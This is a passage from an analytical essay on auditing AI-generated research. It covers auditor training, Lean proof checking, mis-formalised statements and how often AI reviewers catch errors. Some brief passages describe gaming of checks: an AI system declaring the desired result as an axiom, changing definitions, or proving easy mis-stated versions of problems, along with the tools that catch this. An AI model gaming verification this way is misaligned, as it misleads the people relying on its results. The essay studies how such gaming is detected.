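Auditors in the invented subfield can read only 24 of the 100 papers it receives each month, so it needs more auditors. Training new ones will take years if they have to become researchers first, but it might take only weeks if people can learn to check research without learning to do it.

### The usual route

Nearly everyone who can judge frontier research learned to do so by doing research, usually starting with a doctorate. The US National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics surveys people as they finish their doctorates. Its *Median years to research doctorate, by trend broad field of doctorate* gives a 2024 median for science and engineering of 6.8 years from starting graduate school, or 5.6 from starting the doctoral programme. In mathematics and statistics, the medians were 6.1 and 5.3 years.

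Research training may be getting longer. Researchers have to learn what is already known before they can add to it, and the number of papers published each year doubles about every 13 years. Jones (2010), in *As Science Evolves, How Can Science Policy?*, calls this the burden of knowledge and expects people to respond by studying for longer and specialising more narrowly. Among 6,541 US inventors, the age at first patent rose at a rate of 6.57 years per century. Three in four of the scientists who did Nobel-winning work before 1900 had a doctorate by age 25, compared with one in five of those who did such work after 1980.

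An exception in physics supports his explanation. Between 1900 and 1927, as quantum mechanics replaced older theories, Nobel-winning physicists got their doctorates and did their best work at younger ages than before, while both ages kept rising in other fields. A new theory can make much of the old knowledge unnecessary, so newcomers have less to learn.

The patent data cover only 1985 to 1999, though, so the rise over that period was less than a year. The time taken to earn a US doctorate in science and engineering hasn't risen steadily. The median, counted from the start of graduate school, was 6.4 years in 1974, 7.7 in 1994 and 6.8 in 2024. Some of the extra training may now happen in postdoctoral jobs, or researchers may have coped mainly by specialising. Narrower specialisation would be a problem for auditing even if training took no longer, because each auditor would be qualified to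 judge fewer papers.

Mathematicians seem to be both training longer and collaborating more as knowledge accumulates. *The Burden of Knowledge in Mathematics* (Brendel and Schweitzer, 2019) followed 48,851 researchers who had published in ten leading journals over 64 years. The average age at which researchers first published in one of these journals rose, as did the number of co-authors per article. Stiffer competition for space in the journals could also explain the rise in age.

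*Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?* studies what happened when the collapse of the Soviet Union suddenly gave other mathematicians access to research they hadn't seen. In the subfields of theoretical mathematics where Soviet researchers had been strongest, teams grew more than in other subfields and researchers became more specialised. OpenAI's October release might have a similar effect. If specialists respond by narrowing their interests, fewer of the subfield's 60 people will be able to judge any given paper.

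An auditor may not need all of a researcher's training. A year of graduate number theory was enough to check the short version of the unit distance proof.

### What hours of practice predict

In 1993, the psychologist Anders Ericsson and two colleagues reported that the best young violinists at a music academy had practised alone for about 10,000 hours by early adulthood, thousands more than weaker players. They concluded that the amount of practice largely accounts for differences in skill. If that were true of auditing, a subfield could produce good auditors just by giving trainees enough practice.

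Later studies found a weaker connection between deliberate practice and performance. Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald (2020), in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*, describe their earlier analysis of 88 studies, in which practice explained 14% of the variation in performance overall. It explained 24% in games, 23% in music and 20% in sports, but only 5% in education and 1% in professions. Macnamara and Maitra (2019), in *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance*, repeated the violin study with a double-blind procedure and did not replicate its core finding.

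Part of the disagreement is about what counts as practice. Ericsson and Harwell (2019), in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*, object that the analysis of 88 studies used a much broader definition than the original. Ericsson (2020), in *Given that the detailed original criteria for deliberate practice have not changed*, complains that it even included attending lectures. With his stricter definition, practice explains more than half of the variation after a correction for measurement error. But Hambrick and colleagues point out that Ericsson rejected 87 of the 88 studies, including several of his own that he had cited as evidence for deliberate practice.

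Neither side thinks people can become experts without training. The 1% figure means that years of experience are a poor guide to who is good, but everyone in a profession may still improve enormously with practice and differ for other reasons. In a study of a Buenos Aires chess club, players who became masters reported needing anywhere from 3,016 to 23,608 hours of practice. If auditors vary half as much, a course of fixed length will pass some trainees too early and hold others back for years. It would be better to let trainees qualify by finding planted errors.

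### A checklist for beginners

The most encouraging evidence for fast training comes from medicine. For *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* (2019), Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues recruited 119 people, mostly doctors, who had never reviewed a clinical trial. Each completed an online course with feedback on practice extracts, then spent up to half an hour examining one manuscript with a checklist.

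The checklist covered eight kinds of information that a trial report should contain, such as how the researchers assigned patients to treatments. It also covered whether the main outcome was the one the researchers had registered. Two experienced reviewers of medical evidence supplied the correct answers.

The beginners identified 86% of the badly reported items across the eight kinds of information. The journals' own reviewers, about 2.5 per manuscript, together identified 20%. But the beginners also wrongly faulted 39% of the well-reported items, compared with 23% for the journals' reviewers.

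The comparison is somewhat unfair because nobody had specifically asked the journals' reviewers to look for these things. Even so, their complaints were surprisingly uninformative. Across all nine questions, 38% of the items they faulted really were inadequate, about the same as the 39% expected from picking items at random. Of the items the beginners faulted, 59% were inadequate.

The beginners' results varied a great deal between items:

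| What the manuscript should report | Badly reported items found | Well-reported items wrongly faulted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trial registration | 89% | 5% |
| How the researchers generated the random sequence | 76% | 15% |
| How they hid upcoming treatment assignments | 82% | 28% |
| What happened to the participants at each stage | 92% | 79% |
| Harms to participants | 97% | 92% |

Beginners did well when they only had to look for a registration number. When they had to decide whether a paper reported harms adequately, they faulted nearly every paper, so their objections barely helped separate adequate reports from inadequate ones. Beginners auditing AI-generated research would probably have the same problem. A checklist can remind a beginner to ask whether an AI system left failed training runs out of its paper, but deciding whether the missing runs matter takes more knowledge.

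This kind of training therefore suits the parts of an audit that outsiders can do, such as rerunning code and checking references, and could free some of the specialists' time within weeks.

Giving the same checklist to busy reviewers doesn't seem to work. Speich, Mann and colleagues (2023), in *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*, ran two trials in which journals emailed reviewers ten items to check. Published clinical trial reports adequately covered 69% of the items when reviewers got the email and 67% when they didn't. Published trial protocols covered 46% either way.

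These trials measured the final articles, so perhaps the reviewers asked for changes and the authors ignored them. But authors can respond well when someone has the job of checking. In *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, an expert on reporting guidelines spent an average of 87 minutes on each of 12 manuscripts. Six of the nine that went on to revision received the maximum score.

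Other training for reviewers has mostly been disappointing. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues, 2016) combined five comparisons of training with normal practice and found no improvement in review quality. The training methods included workshops, feedback from editors and having new reviewers discuss their reports with a senior colleague.

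Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a later review of ten trials, also found little or no benefit, with low confidence in most of the evidence. Only the BMJ trial counted the errors reviewers found, and training helped a little there. Training was more successful in *Grant Peer Review* (Sattler, McKnight and colleagues, 2015), where a video helped 75 professors use a grant-scoring scale more accurately and consistently. But using a scale correctly is much easier to teach than finding an unfamiliar error, and Cochrane rates the evidence on agreement between reviewers as very uncertain.

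Most reviewer training is also very short. *Limited online training opportunities exist for scholarly peer reviewers* (Willis, Cobey and colleagues, 2023) found 20 openly available courses, 13 of which took less than an hour. These results are therefore weak evidence of what a year of practice with feedback could do.

Adding a reviewer who already had a different skill did help in Bruce's review. In two trials at a Spanish medical journal, adding a statistical reviewer improved the final manuscripts by about 0.6 standard deviations. The size of the effect is uncertain because it comes from only 105 manuscripts at one journal, but the result suggests that recruiting a statistician may be more useful than giving a cardiologist a day of statistics training.

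### Skills that people have learned quickly

Some longer programmes have produced striking results outside research. DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid for a Digital Tutor that taught navy recruits to maintain computer networks in a 16-week course. Its designers studied how expert human tutors teach individual students, then built software to do the same.

J. D. Fletcher and John Morrison of the Institute for Defense Analyses tested 12 Digital Tutor graduates against 12 navy technicians with about nine years' experience and 12 graduates of a longer conventional course. Working in teams, the Digital Tutor graduates solved 74% of the network problems they attempted, the experienced technicians 52%, and the conventional graduates 38%. The differences were large, though the groups were small.

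People can also learn some visual skills quickly. Professional chick sexers learn over years to tell male from female chicks by small differences in shape. In 1987, the psychologists Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar asked a veteran what to look for and put the answer on a single page. Reading the page raised the accuracy of people with no experience from about 60% to 84% on a set of photographs. Professionals got 72% on the same photographs, though they do far better with live chicks.

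Philip Kellman and Mary Kaiser taught people who had never flown to interpret aircraft instruments, using many quick examples with immediate feedback instead of a written rule. After an hour or two, the trainees were about as accurate as experienced pilots, and faster.

People can learn to repair networks and sex chicks because someone can tell whether the network works again or whether the chick is male or female. The instructors could also prepare hundreds of similar problems. But a paper at the frontier of research may contain a kind of mistake that no instructor has seen, and the instructor may not know whether a trainee's objection is right.

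Robert Hoffman and colleagues deal with a harder kind of expertise in *Accelerated Expertise* (2014). They suggest collecting the difficult cases that experts meet only occasionally, so that a trainee can work through many in a short time. The book proposes research more than it reports successful training, but the approach fits auditing well. A trainee could read one of the AI-written proofs from First Proof's second round, list its errors and compare them with the referees' reports.

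Planted errors would give trainees more cases to learn from. Suppose a trainee reads one paper a month for five years, each with one planted error. At the usual detection rate of 0.29, the trainee would miss about 43 of the 60 errors but learn of each miss immediately. A working specialist in the subfield might learn of only two or three misses in a career.

Studying the collection should teach trainees to recognise similar errors, but it may help less with the errors of newer AI systems. For example, a trainee who learned to look for skipped steps could miss the errors of a system that writes out every step. The organisers would need to keep adding recent cases and test trainees on papers from systems they hadn't studied.

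### Training 60 more auditors

Suppose the invented subfield decides to double its number of experts. Each of the 60 experts trains one person for five years, about the length of a US doctoral programme, and spends three of their eight monthly hours on the training. Five per cent of the experts leave each year. The trainees can't yet audit papers by themselves.

The number of auditors after five years is

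(60 × 0.95⁵) + 60 = 46 + 60 = 106

if every trainee finishes. They have about 850 hours a month between them, enough for 43 careful reads, so the subfield catches 2.5 flawed papers a month instead of 1.4.

Before that, it catches fewer. Training takes 180 hours a month, so the time for checking immediately falls from 480 hours to 300, enough for 15 papers. It then falls further as experts leave and the others take over their trainees. By the end of the fifth year, 46 experts are training 60 people and have 191 hours a month left for checking, which covers fewer than ten papers.

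Over five years, training uses 10,800 hours, enough for 540 careful reads that would have caught about 31 flawed papers. The new auditors need about two years to make up the lost hours, so until around year seven, the subfield has done less checking in total than if it had trained no one. But without training, it would have only 46 auditors after five years and could read 19 papers a month.

The result depends mostly on how many people finish:

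| Assumption | Auditors when training ends | Papers read per month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As above | 106 | 43 |
| A third of the trainees drop out | 86 | 35 |
| Only half as many trainees start | 76 | 31 |
| 10% of experts leave each year | 95 | 38 |
| Training takes seven years | 102 | 41 |
| Training takes two years | 114 | 46 |

Three hours a month is also a modest allowance for supervision, and it assumes that trainees learn most of the subfield elsewhere, for example as doctoral students. If each trainee needed six hours a month, the remaining experts would have only 11 hours for checking at the end of the fifth year, about half the time one careful read takes. If each expert instead trained two people at three hours each, training would take the same time but produce 166 auditors.

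If every auditor trained one new person in each five-year period, the pool would grow by 77% per period, or about 12% a year. The share of papers left unread would stay the same if AI output also grew by 12% a year. But if output grew by 70% a year, as at ICLR, the subfield's 100 papers a month would become about 1,420 after five years, and its 106 auditors would read 3% of them.

### Borrowing and paying specialists

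Retraining specialists from nearby fields should be quicker than training students, because these specialists already know how to work through a paper and often know the methods. Like chess experts playing outside their usual openings, they would probably be weaker than specialists in the field but much better than beginners.

They would still have to learn the subfield. If that took two years at the same three hours a month, the subfield would then have 114 auditors. The training would use 4,320 hours, which the new auditors would make up in about nine months.

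Auditors retrained for one subfield would have to come from others. If the same share of authors were able and willing to audit throughout the wider field of 60,000, it would have about 1,200 auditors. One subfield could borrow 60 of them, or 5%, without much harm. But if AI output grew everywhere, every subfield would want to borrow auditors, and retraining would mostly move the shortage from one subfield to another.

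A faster remedy is to buy more time from existing specialists. If the 60 were each paid to spend one day a week on audits, or 32 hours a month, they would have 1,920 hours in total and could read 96 of the 100 papers, more than twice as many as after five years of training.

At an assumed $100 an hour, the extra time would cost about $1.7 million a year. Each careful read would cost $2,000, more than the $100 to $1,000 in computing that Leech and colleagues roughly estimate for generating one of OpenAI's October results. An AI company could still pay for an audit of each result.

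Small payments have had little effect on peer reviewers. The journal *Critical Care Medicine* offered some reviewers $250 for a report and offered others nothing. About 53% of those offered money agreed to review, compared with 48% of the rest. The paid reviewers returned their reports slightly sooner, and the quality of the reports was similar. The trial doesn't show how many specialists would accept a day's relief from teaching each week, which is a very different offer.

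*The Peer Review Process* warns that points for reviewing could encourage people to take papers outside their expertise. Paying auditors by the report would create the same temptation, so it would be safer to pay them for their time and have someone else assign the papers.

This remedy cannot continue indefinitely either. Auditing one day a week multiplies the hours by four, but output growing at 70% a year also quadruples in 2.6 years. Specialists who spend more and more time auditing also do less research, and their knowledge may go out of date. The subfield could use the extra hours to train people without checking less.

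### When AI does the junior work

Future auditors usually learn by doing work that senior researchers don't want to do, such as routine calculations and debugging. AI systems now do much of this work faster than students can. A supervisor who gives it to an AI system saves time, but the student may not learn to recognise a wrong result.

Some experimental evidence supports this worry. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a software library they didn't know, and randomly gave some of them an AI assistant. On a test afterwards, the programmers who had used AI averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, the part of programming closest to an audit. The exercise was short, and people might catch up with longer practice.

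How students use AI also affects how much they learn. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students different kinds of help with mathematics. Students who had practised with an ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower on a later exam, taken without AI, than students who had practised without it. A version that gave hints designed by teachers largely avoided the harm. A supervisor could similarly let a student use AI only after attempting the calculation alone.

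Experienced people may also lose skills. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The study wasn't randomised, so changes in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. If a specialist's detection rate fell by the same proportion, from 0.29 to 0.23, the 60 specialists would catch 1.1 flawed papers a month instead of 1.4.

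Fewer people may want to become researchers. Jones argues that longer training makes scientific careers less attractive, and a student who expects AI to do most of the research has another reason to choose a different career. If fewer students started doctorates in 2026, the number awarded would not fully reflect the drop until the early 2030s. NCSES counted 57,806 new US doctorates in 2023 and 58,131 in 2024, but most of those graduates had started well before AI systems could do research.

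About 14 trainees must finish every five years to keep the subfield at 60 auditors, even if nobody loses any skill.

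## What machine-checked proofs leave for people to check

Training auditors takes years, but in mathematics a computer can do the longest part of an audit, which is checking the proof step by step. The checks left for people depend on how the software works.

### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is a program for writing mathematics so exactly that a computer can check it. It relies on a strict idea of proof that goes back to David Hilbert. As Nesterov (2026) restates it in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, a proof is a list of formal statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Mathematicians almost never write proofs this way by hand, because even a modest argument needs a huge number of steps.

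In Lean, the proof assistant most popular with mathematicians, an author writes definitions, a statement that uses them, and a proof of the statement. The author can produce the proof by any method, including asking an AI system for it. A small program called the kernel then checks every step against the rules of Lean's logic. Acceptance depends only on this check, so a proof that passes is as good from an unreliable model as from a careful mathematician.

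People who write formal proofs usually build on existing definitions and theorems. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that Lean's main library, Mathlib, has nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions from more than 700 contributors. Hales's own formal proof of the Kepler conjecture took about 20 work-years. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's last theorem that its AI had written in 11 days.

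Lean's kernel, the program that checks proofs, can have bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls a short spike of them in 2026, when AI models became very good at finding them. He has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit one without being asked to. Lean's developers recommend running several independently written checkers on each proof, since two programs are unlikely to share a bug, and Breitner has built a checker that comes with its own formal proof of reliability. If a proof passes several checkers, a mistake in the theorem's statement is a much bigger worry than a mistake in the checking.

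### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

Fermat's last theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *x*ⁿ + *y*ⁿ = *z*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Someone might write it in Lean like this:

```
∀ x y z n : ℕ, n > 2 → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

Lean accepts as meaningful the statement that, for all natural numbers *x*, *y*, *z* and *n*, if *n* is greater than 2, then *xⁿ* + *yⁿ* ≠ *zⁿ*. But the statement is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The example is adapted from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog.

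Someone would soon notice this mistake, because nobody can prove a false statement. Mistakes that make a statement easier to prove are more dangerous. If the author had excluded zero but typed *n* = 3 instead of *n* > 2, the code would state only a case known since the eighteenth century, and a correct proof of that case would pass.

AI systems that attempt many open problems at once will tend to find these easy versions. Suppose 14 of 100 formal statements are wrong, seven of them in ways that make the problem easy. If a system proves those seven and one in twenty of the 86 correct statements, about seven of its eleven proofs will answer the wrong question. A stronger system that proved half of the correct statements would have the same seven bad proofs among 50. This may partly explain why so many of the early proofs on Left to Solve missed the intended question.

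An author can also cheat, or let an AI system cheat, by declaring the desired result as an axiom or by changing a definition that the statement uses. Software catches most of this. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, accept AI proofs of open problems only if they pass Comparator, a tool that checks that the submission proves exactly the same statement as a trusted copy, with the same definitions and only Lean's three standard axioms. Comparator then runs the proof through the kernel again.

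A person still has to approve the trusted copy, and sometimes the original English has more than one meaning. For example, one of Erdős's problems depends on the meaning of "density". In an earlier project, an AI agent disproved the claim under one reading of the word and proved it under another. The claim is still open under a third reading.

### How often the statements are wrong

The best evidence comes from a careful attempt to get statements right. In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) translated the main theorems of 50 recent papers into Lean by hand. A team with Lean experience and expertise in several fields then reviewed every translation in depth. After this review, AI audits found mistakes in 11 of the 50.

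That is 22%, with a standard error of about six percentage points. The team fixed the mistakes before release, and no more have been found since. The number of mistakes the human reviewers had already caught is unknown, so 22% isn't a detection rate. But it shows that a careful review by competent people can miss many errors.

In seven other cases, the AI audits found that a published theorem was false as stated because the paper had left out an assumption. Nearly all of these omissions were trivial. For example, one inequality fails when a quantity equals 1, because its logarithm is then 0. A human reader would fill in the assumption without noticing, but a formal statement has to include it.

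By October 2026, FormalConjectures, a collection of mostly open problems maintained by Google DeepMind, held 3,604 statements and had merged 511 fixes to statements that had been formalised incorrectly, or about 14 fixes per 100 statements. The share of faulty statements could be lower, because some may have needed several fixes, or higher, because others may not have been noticed yet.

In OpenAI's October release, 290 theorems came with Lean code, but Buzzard estimates that for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and Buzzard suspects that it published before some of the formalisations were complete. Still, a reader who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily be misled.

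### Who can check a statement

Reading a statement is usually much less work than reading its proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that for OpenAI's August release, a reader could check twelve formal statements instead of 249 pages. But a statement is only as short as the definitions it depends on:

| Statement | What a person must check beyond Mathlib |
| --- | --- |
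| Riemann hypothesis | Nothing |
| Classification of finite simple groups | About 5,600 lines |
| Hodge conjecture | Over 10,000 lines |

A company called Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The proof's definitions come from an AI-generated library, and Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the ones for the most exotic groups. He thinks the strongest evidence that these definitions are right is that the proof exists. This is reasonable, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

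Many results have no formal statement to check, because Mathlib lacks the definitions needed to write one. Browning and colleagues went through all 207 papers that the *Annals* had published since 2020 and formally stated the main results of about a quarter. They covered eight of 13 papers in combinatorics, but only two of 29 on partial differential equations. Writing all 50 took ten months, but people using AI systems had submitted accepted proofs of 40 less than seven weeks after the statements went online.

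AI systems could write the missing definitions too. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support large-scale formalisation but fear that doing it as quickly as possible would cause lasting damage. Statements are harder to trust when nobody has read the definitions they are built on.

The person checking a statement also needs to know both Lean and the field, and people don't often know both. Someone who reads Lean would know, for example, that ℕ includes zero. Knowledge of the field is needed because papers often rely on conventions that experts never write down, as Browning's team found, such as which of several meanings of "solution" applies to an equation. When the team couldn't tell what a theorem meant, they asked the people who had proved it. A Lean expert and a specialist in the field could work as a pair, much as experts in different areas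 did on the unit distance proof.

Suppose six of the invented subfield's 60 specialists can read Lean, and checking a statement takes one of them an hour. Together they have 48 hours a month, so they could check 48 statements while the other 54 specialists read about 21 papers in full. If enough papers came with formal proofs, the subfield could then cover nearly 70 of its 100 papers instead of 24. But a statement as long as the classification's would take 56 hours at an assumed 100 lines an hour, which is more time than the six have in a month.

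The short check could also be more useful than a full read. If 14% of statements are wrong, and a reader catches half of those and wrongly rejects 10% of the correct ones, about 8% of the statements that pass will be wrong. If 22% are wrong, as in the *Annals* set, the figure rises to 14%. After a twenty-hour read of an ordinary paper, it is 16.5%.

### The Navier–Stokes result

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar problems is to determine whether a smooth flow can blow up, meaning that it becomes infinitely fast somewhere. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that this can happen. According to Quanta Magazine, a group of 10,000 AI agents found the result. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that formalising and verifying it took another 17 hours.

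Under OpenAI's theorem, a smooth outside force acting only in a limited region can drive a fluid from rest to unbounded speed in a finite time. This matches option C of the official Clay problem, written by Charles Fefferman in 2000, which allows such a force. But most experts had been thinking about a fluid with no outside force. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago told Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, that the Clay problem is settled but the main problem is not. Ten days after the announcement, three mathematicians posted a proof that OpenAI's method can't work without a very contrived force.

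The formal claim matched the official wording, but specialists still disagreed about whether it was the right question. A Lean expert comparing the two texts would have found nothing wrong. Only people who knew the subject could say that the force was crucial.

A second dispute was about whether the Lean code matches the written paper. OpenAI's code repository described its contents as formalisations of the paper's results. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* and found differences. In one lemma, the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean result is weaker because it needs five. For another estimate, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different argument.

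Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean proof can't show that the written proof is correct, though they accept the theorem and don't claim that the paper has an error. In a simpler test, they gave ChatGPT a wrong proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², when it should be (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). When they asked ChatGPT to write this argument in Lean, it produced a correct proof with the right factors.

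Lean may not have checked every lemma in the paper. This hardly matters to someone who only wants to use the theorem, but it does matter to anyone who takes a lemma from the paper. Auditing the whole paper, not just its main theorem, therefore still requires someone to read it or compare each lemma with the code.

### The Riemann hypothesis

When Alpöge released his 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, the conditions for checking it were nearly ideal. The statement was already in Mathlib, where experts in both Lean and number theory had vetted it. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reproduces the statement, which takes one line. The statement is that every zero of the zeta function has real part ½, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The line also excludes the point 1, where the function is undefined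 in ordinary mathematics but Lean has to assign it a value.

Software did the remaining checks. Sutherland confirmed that all 175,187 files compiled and that the proof used only the three standard axioms. One independent checker took 28 minutes to check the proof, and Breitner's took just over three minutes. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two separate tools found the theorem identical to Mathlib's statement.

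The communities could certify the proof within a day partly because people with no stake in it had already settled the statement. For most of October's results, OpenAI supplied both the statement and the proof. At least for well-known problems, journals could copy the Riemann arrangement by having someone other than the authors write or approve the formal statement before a proof is submitted. A theorem nobody had thought of before will have no statement prepared in advance.

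### Whether a result is new

Machine-checking a proof doesn't establish that the theorem is new. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) surveyed 38 groups of papers from OpenAI's October release, using AI to read them and search the literature. One recurring pattern was that papers rediscovered earlier work without citing it. Xie treats these judgements of novelty as provisional because the searches weren't exhaustive.

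People can do this work while a proof is being formalized. When Claude found a new result about the zeta function in August, Anthropic had one staff member work with Claude on a Lean proof while two mathematicians examined how the result related to earlier research. That comparison still takes a specialist, and having a verified proof does little to shorten it.

### Experiments and concepts

Nesterov observes that natural science depends on believing that somebody did an experiment correctly. No proof can establish that. When a machine learning paper includes a theorem, Lean can check that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but not that the assumptions hold for a real model or that the researchers reported their failed training runs.

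Suppose the invented subfield were experimental, and only five of its 20 flawed papers each month had their error in the mathematics. Formally verifying every derivation, even perfectly, would still leave 15 papers a month with errors in the data, the measurements or the interpretation.

Machine-checked proofs help even less with conceptual work. To prove in Lean that a model isn't scheming, someone would first have to mathematically define scheming, the model and its surroundings. Specialists would then argue about whether the definition of scheming was right, which is the kind of judgement the proof was supposed to replace.

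## How much AI assistance adds to a human auditor

Most research has no formal statement for a proof checker to verify, so somebody has to read the paper. AI systems can read papers too, far more cheaply than specialists can, and there are three obvious ways to combine the two. An AI system can search a paper for possible errors, which a person then confirms or dismisses. A person can review the paper and have an AI system comment on the review. Or an AI system can judge papers alone, while people check a sample of its verdicts.

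### Proposing errors and confirming them

OSVerify is a system that searches for errors and then tests its own objections. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, built it on the idea that it is easier to judge one specific objection than to work out whether anything in a long argument is wrong. It checks a proof in four steps:

1. An agent called the proposer splits the proof in two and then splits each part again. With the whole proof and its parts, that gives up to seven overlapping passages.
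2. The proposer looks for errors in each passage, with the full proof at hand, and explains how each error could invalidate the result.
3. A second agent, the validator, considers one proposed error at a time. It decides whether the error is imaginary, real but minor, or serious enough to sink the proof. It makes this decision 16 times for each proposed error.
4. The proof's score is the share of "serious" verdicts on its worst error. If the score reaches a threshold, OSVerify rejects the proof.

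Nie and colleagues set the threshold so that OSVerify rejected at most 5% of correct proofs, which is a false alarm rate of 0.05. They then compared its detection rate with that of a simpler method, asking the same model 16 times whether the whole proof is correct and counting the votes:

| Wrong solutions rejected | Counting votes | OSVerify | OSVerify, validator given extra training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
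| Putnam competition problems | 38% | 70% | 90% |
| Hard2Verify, a set of competition-level problems | 69% | 85% | 83% |
| First Proof problems | 36% | 58% | 62% |

The researchers used a weak model to imitate cases where the problems are too hard for the checker to solve. A stronger model would presumably do better, but they chose the threshold on the same proofs that they scored, which slightly inflates the results. The tests are also small. Liu, who helped develop OSVerify, says the First Proof set has 59 wrong proofs and 35 correct ones, so under the 5% limit OSVerify could reject at most one correct proof.

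In these tests OSVerify works as a filter, and people would read only what passes. How much reading that saves depends on how much of the work is wrong. If *p* is the share of sound papers, *d* the filter's detection rate and *f* its false alarm rate, the number of papers people read for each sound one they find is

1 + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *f*))

Suppose an AI system attacks open problems and 5% of its attempts are right. Without a filter, people read 20 attempts for each correct one; with a filter that has *d* = 0.58 and *f* = 0.05, they read 9.4. In the invented subfield, where 80% of the 100 papers each month are sound, the same filter would discard four sound papers a month and leave 84 to read. It would save much more time for someone searching through failed proofs than for someone auditing a literature that is mostly right.

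An auditor can also use OSVerify by reading the errors it proposes. Nie and colleagues ran it on eleven OpenAI preprints, each claiming to solve a central problem in an area of mathematics, and it found a nontrivial mistake in every one. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal models had missed. The preprints' main conclusions still held after revision.

Another case concerned the Manin constant, a number attached to an elliptic curve. Liu and two colleagues had an AI-assisted proof of a conjecture about it that had been open for more than fifty years. Twelve rounds of AI checks with Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found no error in an early draft. OSVerify found one while running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model than Astra, and proposed repairs for the three places the error affected. This suggests the procedure can matter as much as the model.

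Developers choose their case studies, so the case studies don't give a detection rate. A person is also still needed to judge how much a mistake matters. Rejecting every paper with a confirmed mistake would have meant rejecting all eleven preprints, although none of the mistakes overturned a main conclusion.

### How many errors AI reviewers find

In May 2025, AI reviewers were close to useless for auditing research. The best model tested in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* found 21.1% of the errors in a set of published papers, and only 6.1% of the errors it reported were real.

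By November 2026 the figures were very different. In the planted-error test by Zubeldia and colleagues, their own AI reviewer, Skepthical, did best on the astrophysics papers, catching 71% of the errors. Skepthical combines several models with software for checking algebra and numbers. On the machine-learning papers, GPT-5.5 with a long list of instructions did best, catching 81%.

How many errors an AI catches depends heavily on the model and how someone uses it. When asked in a single sentence to write a referee report on the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 caught 61% of the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 37% and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 12%. An auditor therefore learns very little from hearing that "an AI checked this paper". Systems also don't always use the tools they have. The coding agent Claude Code could have downloaded the papers that the astrophysicists cited, but never did. Skepthical,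 which has to read them, caught 47% of the citation errors, while no other system caught more than 27%.

Planted errors may not resemble natural ones. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open AI models, introduces a test called MathErrataBench that avoids this problem. It has 717 known issues in 200 mathematics preprints, mostly ones that the preprints' own authors corrected in later versions. Eleven models read the uncorrected versions. These are the best five:

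| Model | All issues found | Serious issues found | Papers with every issue found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 77% | 96% | 46% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54% | 83% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 81% | 25% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 52% | 79% | 17% |
| GLM-5.3 | 52% | 89% | 17% |

An issue counts as serious if fixing it would take an essentially new proof or a much weaker result, or if no fix is known. There were only 47 serious issues, and Astra found 45. On average, the models found 50% of the issues in formal results but 35% of the places where a paper's prose claimed more than its mathematics supported. Most reviewers of Baxt's invented drug trial also missed that its results didn't support its conclusions.

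Astra's 96% can't be compared fairly with the 29% that journal reviewers managed at the BMJ, because the papers and errors were different and the models were told to list everything they could find, whereas a referee may stop after finding a fatal flaw. Both benchmarks also relied on AI judges to decide whether a report matched a known error. Even so, the choice of papers alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large. For errors that are visible on the page, the best AI reviewers now probably find more than a typical referee does.

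### Trials with working reviewers

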